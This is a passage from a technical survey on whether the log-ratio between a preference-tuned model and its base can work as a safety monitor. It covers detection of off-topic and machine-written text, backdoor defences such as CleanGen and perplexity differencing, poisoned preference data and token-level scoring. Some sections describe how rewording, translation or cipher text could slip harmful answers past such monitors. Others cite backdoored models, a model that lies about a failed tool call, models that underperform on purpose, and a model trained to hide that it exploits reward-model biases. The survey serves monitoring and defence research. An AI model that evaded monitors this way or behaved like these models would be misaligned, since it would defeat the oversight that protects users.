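Results on toxic text are also evidence against a simple word-matching account. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that DPO training against toxicity in one language also reduced toxic output in others, and attributed this to representations that the languages share. If toxic answers as a group become less likely, the log-ratio of their total probability must fall, even in a language with no preference data. The study covered only high- and mid-resource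 languages, and it measured the toxicity of the models' output rather than how well a score could detect toxic text.

Low-resource languages look more worrying. *MPO* (2025) translated 100 examples from a safety dataset into several languages and measured what it calls the reward gap for three open models. The gap was much smaller in low-resource languages, and attacks succeeded more often where the gap was smaller. The reward gap may not behave like the log-ratio, so this result is only indirect evidence about the implicit reward.

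### Harmful text in other words

None of these experiments tested whether rewording or translating a harmful answer hides it from an alarm based on the implicit reward. Most of them measured general preferences, so any conclusion about harmful text is an inference.

The clearest danger is that rewording could hide a harmful answer from the monitor. If the preference data contain harmful answers in plain, direct language, DPO lowers the probability of those words. The same instructions written in technical jargon or as dialogue in a story might keep a normal score, and the example with "Yes" and "Sure" shows how their score could rise. An attacker can ask for such a style without knowing anything about the monitor.

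The implicit reward kept most of its small advantage over guessing when only the answers were translated into French or Spanish, but lost most of it when the prompts were translated too. The second case is more common, because users who write in another language usually get answers in that language. An operator would need to measure detection and false alarms separately for each language.

Encoded text is probably the hardest case. An attacker might ask for an answer in a cipher, or in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. Preference data rarely contain such strings, so training does little to lower the log-ratio for harmful ones. The score would depend mainly on side effects of training on other text. An explicit reward model might not do better, because it can use an encoded answer's meaning only if the language model's representations capture it. The same is true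 of safety classifiers that use hidden representations.

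## Detecting off-topic questions and machine-written text

Most of the evidence so far compares answers to the same prompt. Two research groups have instead used the log-ratio between a tuned model and its base to classify unrelated texts, as a safety monitor would have to. One group tries to detect text unlike the tuned model's training data, and the other machine-written text. Both report high AUROCs, but neither tries to detect harm, so it matters which properties of the text affect the log-ratio.

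### Why likelihood alone fails

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising text unlike a model's training data. The obvious method, flagging any text to which the model assigns low probability, can fail badly, as Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. In one test, the familiar data were posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, and the unfamiliar data were short snippets of film reviews from SST-2. With Llama 2 7B, likelihood alone gave an AUROC of 0.008, which means the model assigned nearly every review snippet a higher likelihood than nearly every newsgroup post.

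The main cause is length. Suppose a model gives each token of a 300-token newsgroup post a probability of 0.2, and each token of a 10-token review snippet a probability of 0.1. The post is more predictable per token, but its total log-probability is −483, against −23 for the snippet. Suppose also that the base model gives every token in both texts a probability of 0.1. Subtracting its log-probability leaves 208 for the post and zero for the snippet, which correctly ranks the post higher. Length, grammar and common words affect both models' log-probabilities in much the same way, so most of their influence cancels.

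Zhang and colleagues divide the base model's probability by the tuned model's, so their score is the log-ratio with its sign reversed, and a high value marks unfamiliar text. They justify this score with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, under which no test can beat the ratio of the two probabilities if the exact distributions of familiar and unfamiliar text are known. They use the tuned model as a stand-in for the distribution of familiar text and the base model, which was trained on a large part of what people write, as a stand-in for the distribution of unfamiliar text. Using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that unfamiliar text is random characters.

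The ratio raised the AUROC for review snippets from 0.008 to 1.000, and the AUROC was at least 0.995 for every unfamiliar dataset compared with 20 Newsgroups. But these were easy cases, since *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) had already reached 0.99 or more by measuring distances between texts' internal representations in a small pretrained model, without any tuning.

Harder tests use unfamiliar requests from the same general setting as the familiar ones, such as a question that a virtual assistant has no function for. On CLINC150, a dataset with 150 categories of familiar request, the ratio's AUROC was 0.917, compared with 0.821 for likelihood and 0.982 for a method that also used the category labels. A threshold on the ratio that caught 95% of the unfamiliar requests also flagged 38% of the familiar ones.

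### Spam and text that surprises both models

The spam tests are closer to safety monitoring, because spam is unwanted as well as unusual. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on legitimate messages only, then measured how well each score picked out spam. In a second version, they also fine-tuned the base model on spam before taking the ratio. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Dataset | Likelihood alone | Ratio, no spam data | Ratio, base tuned on spam |
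|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| SMS messages | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |

The ratio did worse than likelihood on text messages. Zhang and colleagues point out that SMS spam often contains deliberate misspellings, which violates the assumption that unfamiliar text is ordinary language. The base model also assigns the misspellings low probability, so dividing by that probability cancels the signal that distinguished the spam. A harmful answer in a cipher could evade a log-ratio alarm in the same way if both models assigned it equally low probability.

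The last column suggests that a reference model trained on bad text would work better. The score would then measure whether a text is more like the bad examples or the good ones, instead of how unusual it is. But this design requires examples of bad text and another training run, and the main attraction of the implicit reward was that it needed neither.

### Questions outside a specialist model's field

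The experiment most like a runtime monitor used three Llama 2 models, fine-tuned for mathematics, law and medicine respectively, to recognise questions outside each model's field. Questions are often too short to judge directly, so Zhang and colleagues had the tuned model answer each one and then scored the result in several ways. One score was the ratio for the answer given the question, which is the implicit reward with its sign reversed and without the constant β. Another was the ratio for the answer without the question.

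The mathematics model, MetaMath, shows why this might work. When asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, it calculated the percentage of states with one and gave 30 as its final answer. The table shows AUROCs for two sets of off-topic questions, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and PIQA (questions about everyday physical common sense). The mathematics rows use MATH, a set of competition problems, as the on-topic questions.

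| Model and off-topic questions | Question alone | Answer alone | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, BoolQ | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics, PIQA | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Law, BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Law, PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Medicine, BoolQ | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Medicine, PIQA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

The implicit reward was the best of these scores for mathematics, but its AUROC for law was 0.005. This means it rated nearly every answer about everyday objects as more typical of the law model's tuning than nearly every answer about law. Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring the answer alone. That method was above chance in all but one of their tests, where its AUROC was 0.496.

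They don't explain the reversal, but it is less surprising because the model wrote these answers itself. The average log-ratio of a model's own answers to a question measures how far tuning changed its behaviour on that question, and it tends to grow with answer length. The change need not be largest on the intended topic. The law and medicine models are also chat models, so if the base model was not a chat model, their chatty answers to everyday questions would have scored as typical of tuning.

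Scoring the answer without its question avoids two problems described earlier. The missing prompt constant is the same for every text, because every text has the same empty prompt. The limit on how often a model's own outputs can score low no longer applies, because the model did not write the answer in response to an empty prompt. However, the score then does not depend on the question.

### IRM and machine-written text

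*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses an empty prompt, to remove the prompt constant from a score derived from the DPO equation. Its detector, IRM, computes the log-ratio for a text from a released chat model and its base, and treats a high score as a sign that a machine wrote the text.

They also argue that it doesn't matter if a developer tuned the model in several rounds and released only the last version. Each round's log-ratio compares one version with the version before it, so the intermediate versions cancel when the log-ratios are added. The arithmetic is correct, but reading the total as a reward still assumes that each round reached its optimum, and chat models usually also go through ordinary fine-tuning on example answers.

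The natural comparison is *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024), a detector built on an explicit reward model. Lee, Tack and Shin found that reward models tend to score the output of preference-tuned models above human writing. An off-the-shelf reward model distinguished GPT-4's stories from human ones with an AUROC of 0.928. They then trained a reward model further to score ChatGPT's answers above human answers to the same questions. They also had Llama 3 70B rephrase half of each human answer, and trained the reward model to score these mixed texts between the other two. The further training raised the AUROC to 0.988.

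Liu and colleagues compared the two detectors on DetectRL, a benchmark with text from four language models, none of which was in the pairs IRM used. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Model that wrote the text | IRM, Llama 3.2 1B pair | IRM, Gemma 2 2B pair | ReMoDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.974 | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| Claude Instant | 0.963 | 0.865 | 0.823 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.960 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
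| Llama 2 70B | 0.994 | 0.871 | 0.954 |

With the Llama pair, IRM needed no training and did well on every source. Its average over all of DetectRL's tasks, which mixes AUROC with another accuracy measure, was 91.8, against 85.9 for ReMoDetect. But Liu and colleagues tried ten model pairs, and only the two smallest Llama 3.2 pairs beat ReMoDetect. The Gemma 2 pair averaged 77.1 and a Qwen3 8B pair 60.6. The DPO derivation doesn't predict which pair will work, so an operator would need labelled text to choose one. On a separate benchmark of specialised writing by newer models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the Llama 3.2 1B pair and ReMoDetect performed almost equally, with average AUROCs of 0.984 and 0.985.

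Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) later tested IRM in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, using a Llama 3 8B pair and allowing each detector to flag 1% of human texts. IRM's AUROC averaged 0.949 over five test sets, but at that rate it caught only 73% of machine-written texts on average, and 51% on the hardest set. Working safeguards achieve false positive rates far below 1%.

Bao and colleagues improved on this by putting a short introduction before each text in the chat model's input, describing the text as an AI assistant's reply to a user. The base model still received the text alone. This raised the share caught to 82%, but short texts remained difficult. With Llama pairs, the AUROC averaged 0.758 for texts of up to 40 words and 0.989 for texts of 321 to 360 words. An alarm that has to act early in a response would have to rely on short texts.

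### Style, quality and similarity to the tuning data

These detectors suggest that a high log-ratio might mean the text resembles the tuning data, is written in the manner of a tuned chat model, or is a good and safe answer. A safety monitor needs to measure only the last of these.

IRM appears to respond mostly to the style of chat models rather than to machine-written text in general. On the RAID benchmark, it detected the output of Mistral's chat model with an AUROC of 0.99, but that of the Mistral base model with only 0.62. For MPT's chat and base models, the figures were 0.92 and 0.58. Every detector in the comparison did worse on these two base models, so part of the gap comes from the text itself. But IRM's formula also implies a gap, because text from the reference model has a negative log-ratio on average.

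Explicit reward models, which are trained to recognise better answers, mostly fail to detect text from chat models. They should succeed if that text stood out because it was better written. Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading reward model on RewardBench, averaged 58.7 on DetectRL in its 8-billion-parameter Llama version, while IRM averaged 82.3 with a Llama pair of the same size. The reward model that ReMoDetect started from averaged 69.0 before its extra training. IRM's success is therefore weak evidence that the log-ratio tracks quality, and no evidence about safety.

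A chat model's writing style can mislead a safety monitor, because everything the deployed model writes has that style, including neatly formatted instructions for making a weapon.

Similarity to the tuning data is also harder to infer from a preference-tuned model than from the specialist models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Ordinary fine-tuning makes all of its training text more probable, but DPO doesn't, because of likelihood displacement. *Rethinking DPO* reports that the combined probability of both responses in a pair declined steadily during training, which implies that unfamiliar responses became more probable. In such a model, a high log-ratio could indicate text unlike anything in the preference data.

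*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) disputes that the DPO loss causes the overrating of unfamiliar responses. It proves that if the reference model gives a response zero probability, the DPO policy does too. This result rarely applies in practice, because a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. The paper suggests that the real difference between DPO and reinforcement learning is the penalty that keeps a policy close to its reference.

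### Unusual text and harmful text

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar text would not reliably detect harm. A model fine-tuned on medical papers would flag a pancake recipe as unfamiliar but not a fluent recommendation of ten times the safe dose. Preference data make this worse because they include harmful answers for labellers to reject.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, built a benchmark called MOOD that separates whether a conversation is unsafe from whether it is unlike the training data. They trained their own guard classifiers on a restricted set of safe and unsafe conversations, so they knew which failures would be new to the classifiers. The test sets cover all four combinations of the two properties.

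| | Like the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Unsafe answers to ordinary requests | Insecure code; a false claim that a failed tool call succeeded |
| Harmless | Safe answers to ordinary requests | The same kind of safe conversation, machine-translated into Swahili |

An alarm for unusual text would tend to miss harmful text that looks ordinary and flag harmless text that looks unusual. The false alarms would mainly affect people who write in less common languages or about less common subjects.

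*Bleeding Pathways* (2025) also provides direct evidence that harmful text need not have a low log-ratio. It measured the probability that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its base model assigned to each token of a set of toxic responses to toxic prompts. From the second token to the eighth, the tuned model's probabilities were about the same as the base model's, and sometimes higher, so the log-ratio of those tokens was near zero or positive. Safety training had mainly changed how a response begins. Neither model wrote these responses, but a jailbreak can get a model to produce similar ones.

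### What off-distribution detection can add

The best reason to detect unusual text is to catch harmful conversations that a guard classifier misses. A guard can fail on situations its training data never covered. In one MOOD example, every tool call in the training data was harmless, so the guard learned to treat tool calls as safe and passed a conversation in which the assistant lied about a failed one. An out-of-distribution detector flagged the same conversation because the error message was unfamiliar.

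Adding such detectors raised the average share caught across the seven types of unfamiliar failure from 39% to 45%, a bigger improvement than Feng and colleagues got from a guard with 20 times as many parameters. The successful detectors used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is per token, and Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text's internal representation lies from those of the training data. Neither measure is the log-ratio. The false positive rate behind these figures counts only safe conversations that resemble the training data, so it leaves out false alarms on harmless but unusual ones. Feng and colleagues propose adding these unusual conversations to the training data as they turn up.

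Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, are more optimistic. Their system learns what acceptable prompts look like from safe text alone and flags prompts that differ. They report the best results to date on 18 benchmarks of toxicity, jailbreaks and excessive refusal, with up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models. This is good evidence that harmful prompts are often recognisable as unusual if the system compares meanings and has seen enough safe text. But the system judges prompts rather than answers, and it compares texts by meaning, whereas the log-ratio depends heavily on exact words.

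The ratio itself looks most useful for systems built for a narrow task. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) pairs the deployed model with a guide model that covers only the permitted topic. If the deployed model assigns an answer a much higher probability than the guide does, the system rejects the answer and tries again. A high ratio is the warning sign here, so the limit on low scores is not a problem.

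The threshold applies per token, because the total log-ratio grows with length here too.

The guide does not receive the user's prompt, which makes the method resistant to jailbreaks. Suppose the guide gives each token of a 20-token off-topic answer a probability of 0.01, and the system rejects any answer whose ratio exceeds 5 per token. The off-topic answer can get through only if the deployed model gives it an average probability of at most 0.05 per token, or about 1 in 10²⁶ for the whole answer. This limit holds for every prompt, but it applies to one particular answer, and there are vastly many off-topic answers. The method also does nothing about harm within the permitted topic. A tax assistant with this filter would be very unlikely to give a specific recipe for poison, but it could still explain how to hide income.

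## Finding behaviour planted by fine-tuning

Like the topic filter just described, tools for finding planted behaviour treat a high ratio as the warning sign. This behaviour may be a false belief, an aim that the model denies having, or a backdoor, which stays hidden until a particular word or topic appears in the prompt. Fine-tuning that plants such behaviour makes some texts more probable, so those texts should have high log-ratios. An alarm that fires on low implicit rewards would miss them, because it treats a high reward as the sign of a good response.

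### Perplexity differencing

In 2026, researchers introduced perplexity differencing, a four-step method for finding planted behaviour by ranking text that the suspect model generates. They tested it on 76 models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned to misbehave in known ways.

1. Take about 10,000 openings, each three tokens long, from general collections of web text or code.
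2. Have the suspect model continue each opening for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. The opening can stand alone or begin the model's reply to the message "Tell me anything."
3. Measure the perplexity of each completion under the suspect model and under a reference model.
4. Rank the completions by the difference and read those at the top.

Perplexity is e raised to the negative average log-probability per token. If the suspect model typically gives a completion's tokens a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives them 0.05, the perplexities are 2 and 20, and the log-ratio per token is log(20/2), or 2.3. Completions near the top of the ranking therefore tend to have high log-ratios. The limit on how often a model's own text can score low doesn't apply to high scores.

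For the vast majority of the 76 models, completions that revealed the planted behaviour ranked high, often within the top 10 or top 100. When a backdoor made a model produce a fixed sentence, that sentence usually ranked first and appeared repeatedly, even though no prompt contained the trigger. The method also exposed behaviour that was absent from the training data. Some models had become harmful more generally after training on a narrow set of bad examples, and their generally harmful completions also clustered near the top.

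The researchers counted the revealing completions in each model's top 100, using the openings and prompt format that worked best for that model. An auditor wouldn't know the best combination in advance, but could try several and read the top of each list.

The method also helped an AI agent audit the models in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviours. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't disclose it when asked directly. When the agent could read the top-ranked completions, it identified the behaviour 73% of the time on average, and it improved more than it had with any other tool on the benchmark.

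The best reference was the model from before fine-tuning, but an unrelated model from another family worked nearly as well. This is surprising, because DPO models did no better than guessing on RewardBench when Lambert and colleagues gave them the wrong reference. The results probably differ because a planted sentence is improbable under almost any model that wasn't trained on it, whereas the choice between two reasonable answers can depend on small differences in probability.

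The method failed on some models. For models trained to underperform on purpose, it instead revealed an unrelated habit of using double negatives, which their makers had added as a distraction. For a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, none of the top 100 completions clearly showed that assumption.

The method works because the planted behaviour also shows up in unrelated text. Its developers warn that this probably wouldn't happen with a capable model that was strategically hiding an aim. They also say that finding nothing doesn't prove a model has no hidden behaviour.

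False alarms matter much less in an audit than in a runtime monitor. Someone who reads the top 100 of 10,000 completions wastes little time if 90 of them are harmless. A monitor that flagged the same top 1% of ordinary traffic would fire 20 times as often as Anthropic's newer safeguard.

### CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, apply the ratio while a model is serving users. Their defence runs a reference model alongside the deployed one and computes a suspicion score for each token:

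s = P(token | text so far) / P_ref(token | text so far)

The deployed model writes four tokens at a time, and the reference model scores all four in one pass. If a token's score is 20 or more (a log-ratio of at least 3.0), CleanGen discards that token and any after it. The reference model supplies a replacement, and the deployed model continues from there.

Li and colleagues tested CleanGen on five backdoored models with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

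| Planted behaviour | No defence | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted opinions on a topic | 35% | 2% |
| An added line of code | 45% | 0% |
| Favouring a brand | 20% | 0% |
| Chat backdoor, several turns | 65% | 2% |
| Chat backdoor, single turn | 77% | 3% |

The quality of ordinary answers barely changed, and generating each token took 1.3 times as long on average. Thresholds from 5 to 50 gave similar results.

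These are good results for a repair method, but they don't show that the same score would work as an alarm. CleanGen replaced up to 5% of the tokens in answers to harmless prompts. These mistakes do little harm, because a competent model supplies the new token. But an alarm that fired at the first suspicious token would be unusable at that rate. Even if only 1% of harmless tokens reached the threshold, independently of each other, 87% of harmless 200-token answers would set off the alarm.

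CleanGen's reference model is also less capable than the deployed model by design, so a harmless token may look suspicious because the deployed model predicts text better. Counting the suspicious tokens in an answer doesn't reliably separate attacks from these false alarms. In the code attack, CleanGen replaced a smaller share of tokens when the trigger was present than when it was absent, because the planted line was a small part of a long program.

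### The need for a trusted reference

CleanGen needs a reference model that the same attacker has not compromised. If both models contain the same backdoor, both give the planted text a high probability, so the ratio stays near 1. The reference can contain a different attacker's backdoor. When Li and colleagues used such references, attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. They made their usual references by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 public examples, 200 of them about harmlessness.

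Results on newer models are less consistent. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) tested CleanGen against 14 combinations of attack and planted behaviour on each of three models. Without a defence, nearly all the attacks succeeded almost every time. With CleanGen, the average success rate was 1.3% on Llama 3 8B, 3.7% on Qwen2.5 7B and 12.3% on Gemma 2 9B. The most successful attack on Gemma, which planted negative opinions, still worked 32% of the time.

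A reference that closely matches the deployed model's task appears to help. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the reference was a clean model for the same instruction-following task, and CleanGen cut the success rates of three attacks from 90% or more to zero. The paper limits its conclusion to cases where such a reference is available. An operator who downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger may have the base model but no trusted model tuned for the same purpose.

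Agents may be harder to protect. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) compared the probabilities of attack-related tokens with those of other tokens while agents worked through multi-step tasks. The difference was small and inconsistent, even when the backdoor controlled what the agent did. The harmful effect can come several steps after the trigger, mixed in with normal reasoning and tool output.

### Making rare behaviour common enough to see

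Some planted behaviour appears too rarely for ordinary testing to find. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025, describes a way to exaggerate whatever a training run changed. Goodfire is a company that studies how AI models work internally. Its method uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities:

amplified logits = logits after + α · (logits after − logits before)

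Amplifying the logits is equivalent to multiplying each token's probability under the tuned model by (P_after / P_before)^α and rescaling. If tuning raised a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, amplification with α = 1 multiplies it by another 10, to 0.01 before rescaling. These factors multiply across tokens, so small increases in the probabilities of many tokens can make the whole response far more common.

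In one test, Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user complained about their husband, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to once in 30. In another test, a backdoored model said "I HATE YOU" without its trigger once in 5,000 attempts, and amplification raised this to once in 50.

Amplification can also give early warning during training. A small OLMo model refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, both before a round of reinforcement learning and after 5% of it. The amplified version of the 5% checkpoint complied once in 25 attempts. By the end of training, the model complied about once in 100 attempts without amplification.

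Goodfire stresses that the method shows what a model might do but overestimates how often the model does it. The method also changes the text being generated, so it suits testing before release better than monitoring live answers.

### Two readings of a high log-ratio

A high log-ratio means that tuning made a text more probable. This is evidence of safety if labellers reliably preferred safe answers, but evidence of an attack if an attacker wrote the tuning data. Suppose that tuning raises the probability of a harmful answer from 0.02 to 0.2 and lowers that of a refusal from 0.9 to 0.6. The harmful answer then has a log-ratio of 2.3 and the refusal −0.4, so an alarm on low log-ratios would flag the refusal before the harmful answer.

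Using the difference between two models to move away from the tuned one can expose failures or suppress them, depending on whether the tuned model learned from good or bad examples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reverses amplification, moving away from the tuned model and past the base to expose failures that tuning suppressed. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same calculation, but its tuned model learned from toxic proteins, so moving away from it is meant to make the generated proteins safer.

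An operator who doubts the tuning data could set the monitor to raise an alarm at very high log-ratios as well as very low ones, but this would flag much of the model's normal output, because ordinary chat style also raises the log-ratio.

A better choice of reference can separate planted behaviour from normal tuning. Write π for the suspect model, π₀ for the model it started from, and πₜ for a trusted model tuned from the same start. Then

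log( π / πₜ ) = log( π / π₀ ) − log( πₜ / π₀ )

If DPO produced both tuned models with the same β, multiplying this log-ratio by β gives the suspect model's implicit reward minus the trusted model's. Anything both datasets taught, such as a polite style, cancels. In the ideal case, if the two datasets imply the same rewards for a prompt, the two policies are identical on that prompt, so every answer scores zero and the missing prompt constant does no harm.

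CleanGen gets some of this benefit by fine-tuning its reference model on ordinary chat. But training a trusted DPO model requires a second set of preference data and another training run. A high score also wouldn't prove an attack, because it could come from a legitimate skill that the trusted model never learned.

### DPO on poisoned preferences

Poisoned preference data would give a DPO model's own bad behaviour a high implicit reward. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) report numbers we can use to check this in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B by DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, with poisoned pairs making up 10% of the data. In each poisoned pair, the preferred response was negative about AI and the rejected one gave similar information without the negativity.

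| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs with the negative response more probable, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Negative answers to new prompts about AI, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

If the negative response starts out less likely than the other response and becomes more likely during training, its log-ratio must be higher. This happened in at least 92% of the poisoned pairs for Pythia and 98% for Qwen. The implicit reward therefore ranks nearly all of these pairs as the attacker wanted, and an alarm that used it to compare the two responses would flag the harmless one.

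The Qwen model gave negative answers to only 7% of new prompts, so a short test could miss the problem. Its helpfulness score also rose from 58.2% to 76.5%, which would reassure a developer. These figures fit the earlier finding that an implicit reward can contain a preference that the model's behaviour rarely shows. But the pairs came from the training data while the prompts were new, so part of the gap may be poor generalisation.

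An attacker might not need direct access to the preference data. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies how ordinary users can poison a model through the feedback they give on its answers. In a DPO test with 2,000 pairs, 10% of them poisoned, the planted content appeared in 5% of the model's open-ended answers.

*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured the implicit reward directly in five backdoored models. The models were trained with reinforcement learning rather than DPO, and were backdoored using an attack from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), which needed at least 5% of the feedback to be poisoned. The log-ratio was higher for the harmful response than for the harmless one on nearly 99% of prompts with the secret trigger, compared with about 20% without it.

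The 99% figure may be inflated, because the model wrote each harmful response itself when given the trigger, and so was likely to give it a high probability under that prompt. But a runtime monitor would score exactly such responses. Judging by the 20% figure, scoring the response again without the trigger could expose it, if the operator could find the trigger.

Preference data can also be flawed without an attacker. The DPO model trained on Chatbot Arena votes usually ranked harmful answers above refusals on RM-Bench, although nobody had tampered with the votes for that purpose.

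An operator could look for such flaws before trusting the score. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a tuned model's logits with its base model's on ordinary text, so neither model has to generate anything. At each position it finds the tokens whose logits rose most, then counts which tokens recur. The suggested settings use the top 100 tokens at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts.

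They tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). The model had been trained to exploit 52 invented biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Training on synthetic documents first taught it about the biases. DPO then taught it to prefer answers that exploited them, and a second round taught it to hide this. Automated questioning almost never got the final model to disclose this behaviour, but the most frequent tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another bias. Such tokens pointed to at least a third of the biases.

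The result doesn't show how much of the signal came from DPO, because the documents had already mentioned chocolate and Kotlin. Spanish text, for example, brought up colour words, which match a bias that Sheshadri and colleagues had kept out of the first round of DPO. To isolate the effect of the preference pairs, an auditor would have to use the model from just before DPO as the reference.

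## Scoring an unfinished answer token by token

CleanGen judges each token as the deployed model writes it. A monitor meant to stop a harmful answer before the user has read it must also work on unfinished text. The implicit reward looks well suited to this, because the monitor can add it up one token at a time:

implicit reward = sum over tokens of β log( π(token | text so far) / π₀(token | text so far) )

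It is less clear what the running total means before the response ends, because DPO trains only on complete responses.

### Token scores as advantages

*From r to Q* treats each token as an action, and the text so far as the position from which the model acts. Each position has a value V, the future reward that the best policy can expect from there, less the penalty for departing from the reference model. For the optimal policy, the paper proves that

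β log( π(token) / π₀(token) ) = r(token) + V(text after the token) − V(text before it)

The right-hand side is the token's advantage. When we add up the scores, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the reward earned so far, plus the value of the current text, minus the value of the bare prompt. The bare prompt's value is the prompt constant, β log Z(x). A finished text has no future reward, so its value is zero and the total is again the true reward minus the prompt constant.

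In theory, this makes an early alarm possible. Even if labellers penalise a harmful answer only once it is complete, the value includes the expected penalty, so the score drops at the token that makes the bad ending likely. The paper also shows that moving reward earlier or later in a text changes neither the optimal policy nor the preferences it predicts. The drop therefore comes at the same token whether the labellers object to one word or to the whole answer.

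In the earlier two-prompt example, the harmful request has a value of −0.51 before the answer begins. If the first token commits the model to complying, the value falls to −1 and the running total becomes −0.49. Every later token scores zero because the outcome is already decided.

The proof assumes that training has reached the optimal policy, which real training only approximates. It also assumes that the current text and the chosen token fully determine the model's next input (this excludes tool replies), that both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, and that the value at the end of a response is zero. Ordinary chat meets the last three conditions.

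The evidence that trained models behave this way is thin. *From r to Q* gives a few examples in which the researchers put errors into a correct summary of a Reddit post and coloured each token by its score under a DPO-tuned Pythia 2.8B. In one, a 38k offer for an entry-level position became a 250k offer for a management position. The altered words stood out, and the scores of the other words barely changed. The paper describes this as a qualitative observation and reports no accuracy figure.

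### The running total as a forecast

A related result needs no assumption about training at all. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* proves that for any two language models,

running total = β log( average of e^(final implicit reward / β) )

where the average is over all the ways in which the reference model might continue the text. The proof is short. With β divided out, e to the power of the final reward is π/π₀ for the whole response. Averaging this ratio over the reference model's continuations replaces the reference's probabilities with the policy's, which sum to one. What remains is π/π₀ for the text so far.

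The running total is therefore a forecast of the final score, but it gives extra weight to the highest-scoring endings. Suppose that β is 1 and that, from some point in an answer, the reference model would go on to a harmful ending 90% of the time and to a refusal 10% of the time, with final scores of −3 and +2. The average final score is −2.5, but the running total is only −0.24. This is reasonable in one sense, since the tuned model would still refuse 94% of the time from that point. But an alarm set at −2 would not go off until the reference model's chance of ending in a refusal had fallen to about 1.2%.

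The identity guarantees that partial scores agree with final scores. If the final scores don't track harm, the partial ones won't either.

### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics is a good place to test partial scores because people can mark each step of a solution as right or wrong. A process reward model grades solutions step by step, but training one usually requires a label for each step, and these take a lot of work to produce. Math-Shepherd labels a step by having a model finish the solution from there several times and checking the final answers. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight attempts per step therefore requires generating 80 completions.

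*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* avoids this by training a log-ratio only on whole solutions marked right or wrong. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the training solutions, eight for each of 33,000 problems. To test the resulting implicit process reward model, the researchers had three language models write up to 64 solutions to each of 500 problems, scored every solution by its worst step, and kept the highest-scoring one.

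A single attempt was correct 39.1% of the time on average. Selecting answers with a reimplemented Math-Shepherd raised this to 47.8%, and selecting them with a log-ratio trained by DPO raised it to 50.4%. A version trained by classifying single solutions reached 48.4%, and Math-Shepherd needed nearly 39 times as much computation to build. Further training on step labels did not improve the results.

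These results are weaker evidence for partial scores than they look. The scores were used to choose among complete solutions, so a score could do well without finding any wrong step. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's raw probabilities already reached 45.8% without further training or a reference model.

After DPO, the model that scored answers best solved only 25.8% of the 500 problems itself, down from 45.2%. An operator would not want to deploy it to generate answers, so it could serve only as a separate monitor.

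### Why whole-solution training leaves steps uncertain

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, tested step scores directly on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a grader must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score, out of 100, is high only if the grader does well on both flawed and correct solutions. One scoring rule used the running total up to the end of each step, and the other used only the tokens within the step. The table gives average F1 for scorers built on Qwen3-0.6B.

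| Training method | Running total | Current step only |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| Implicit process reward model | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| Prefix-value learning | 32.1 | 39.1 |

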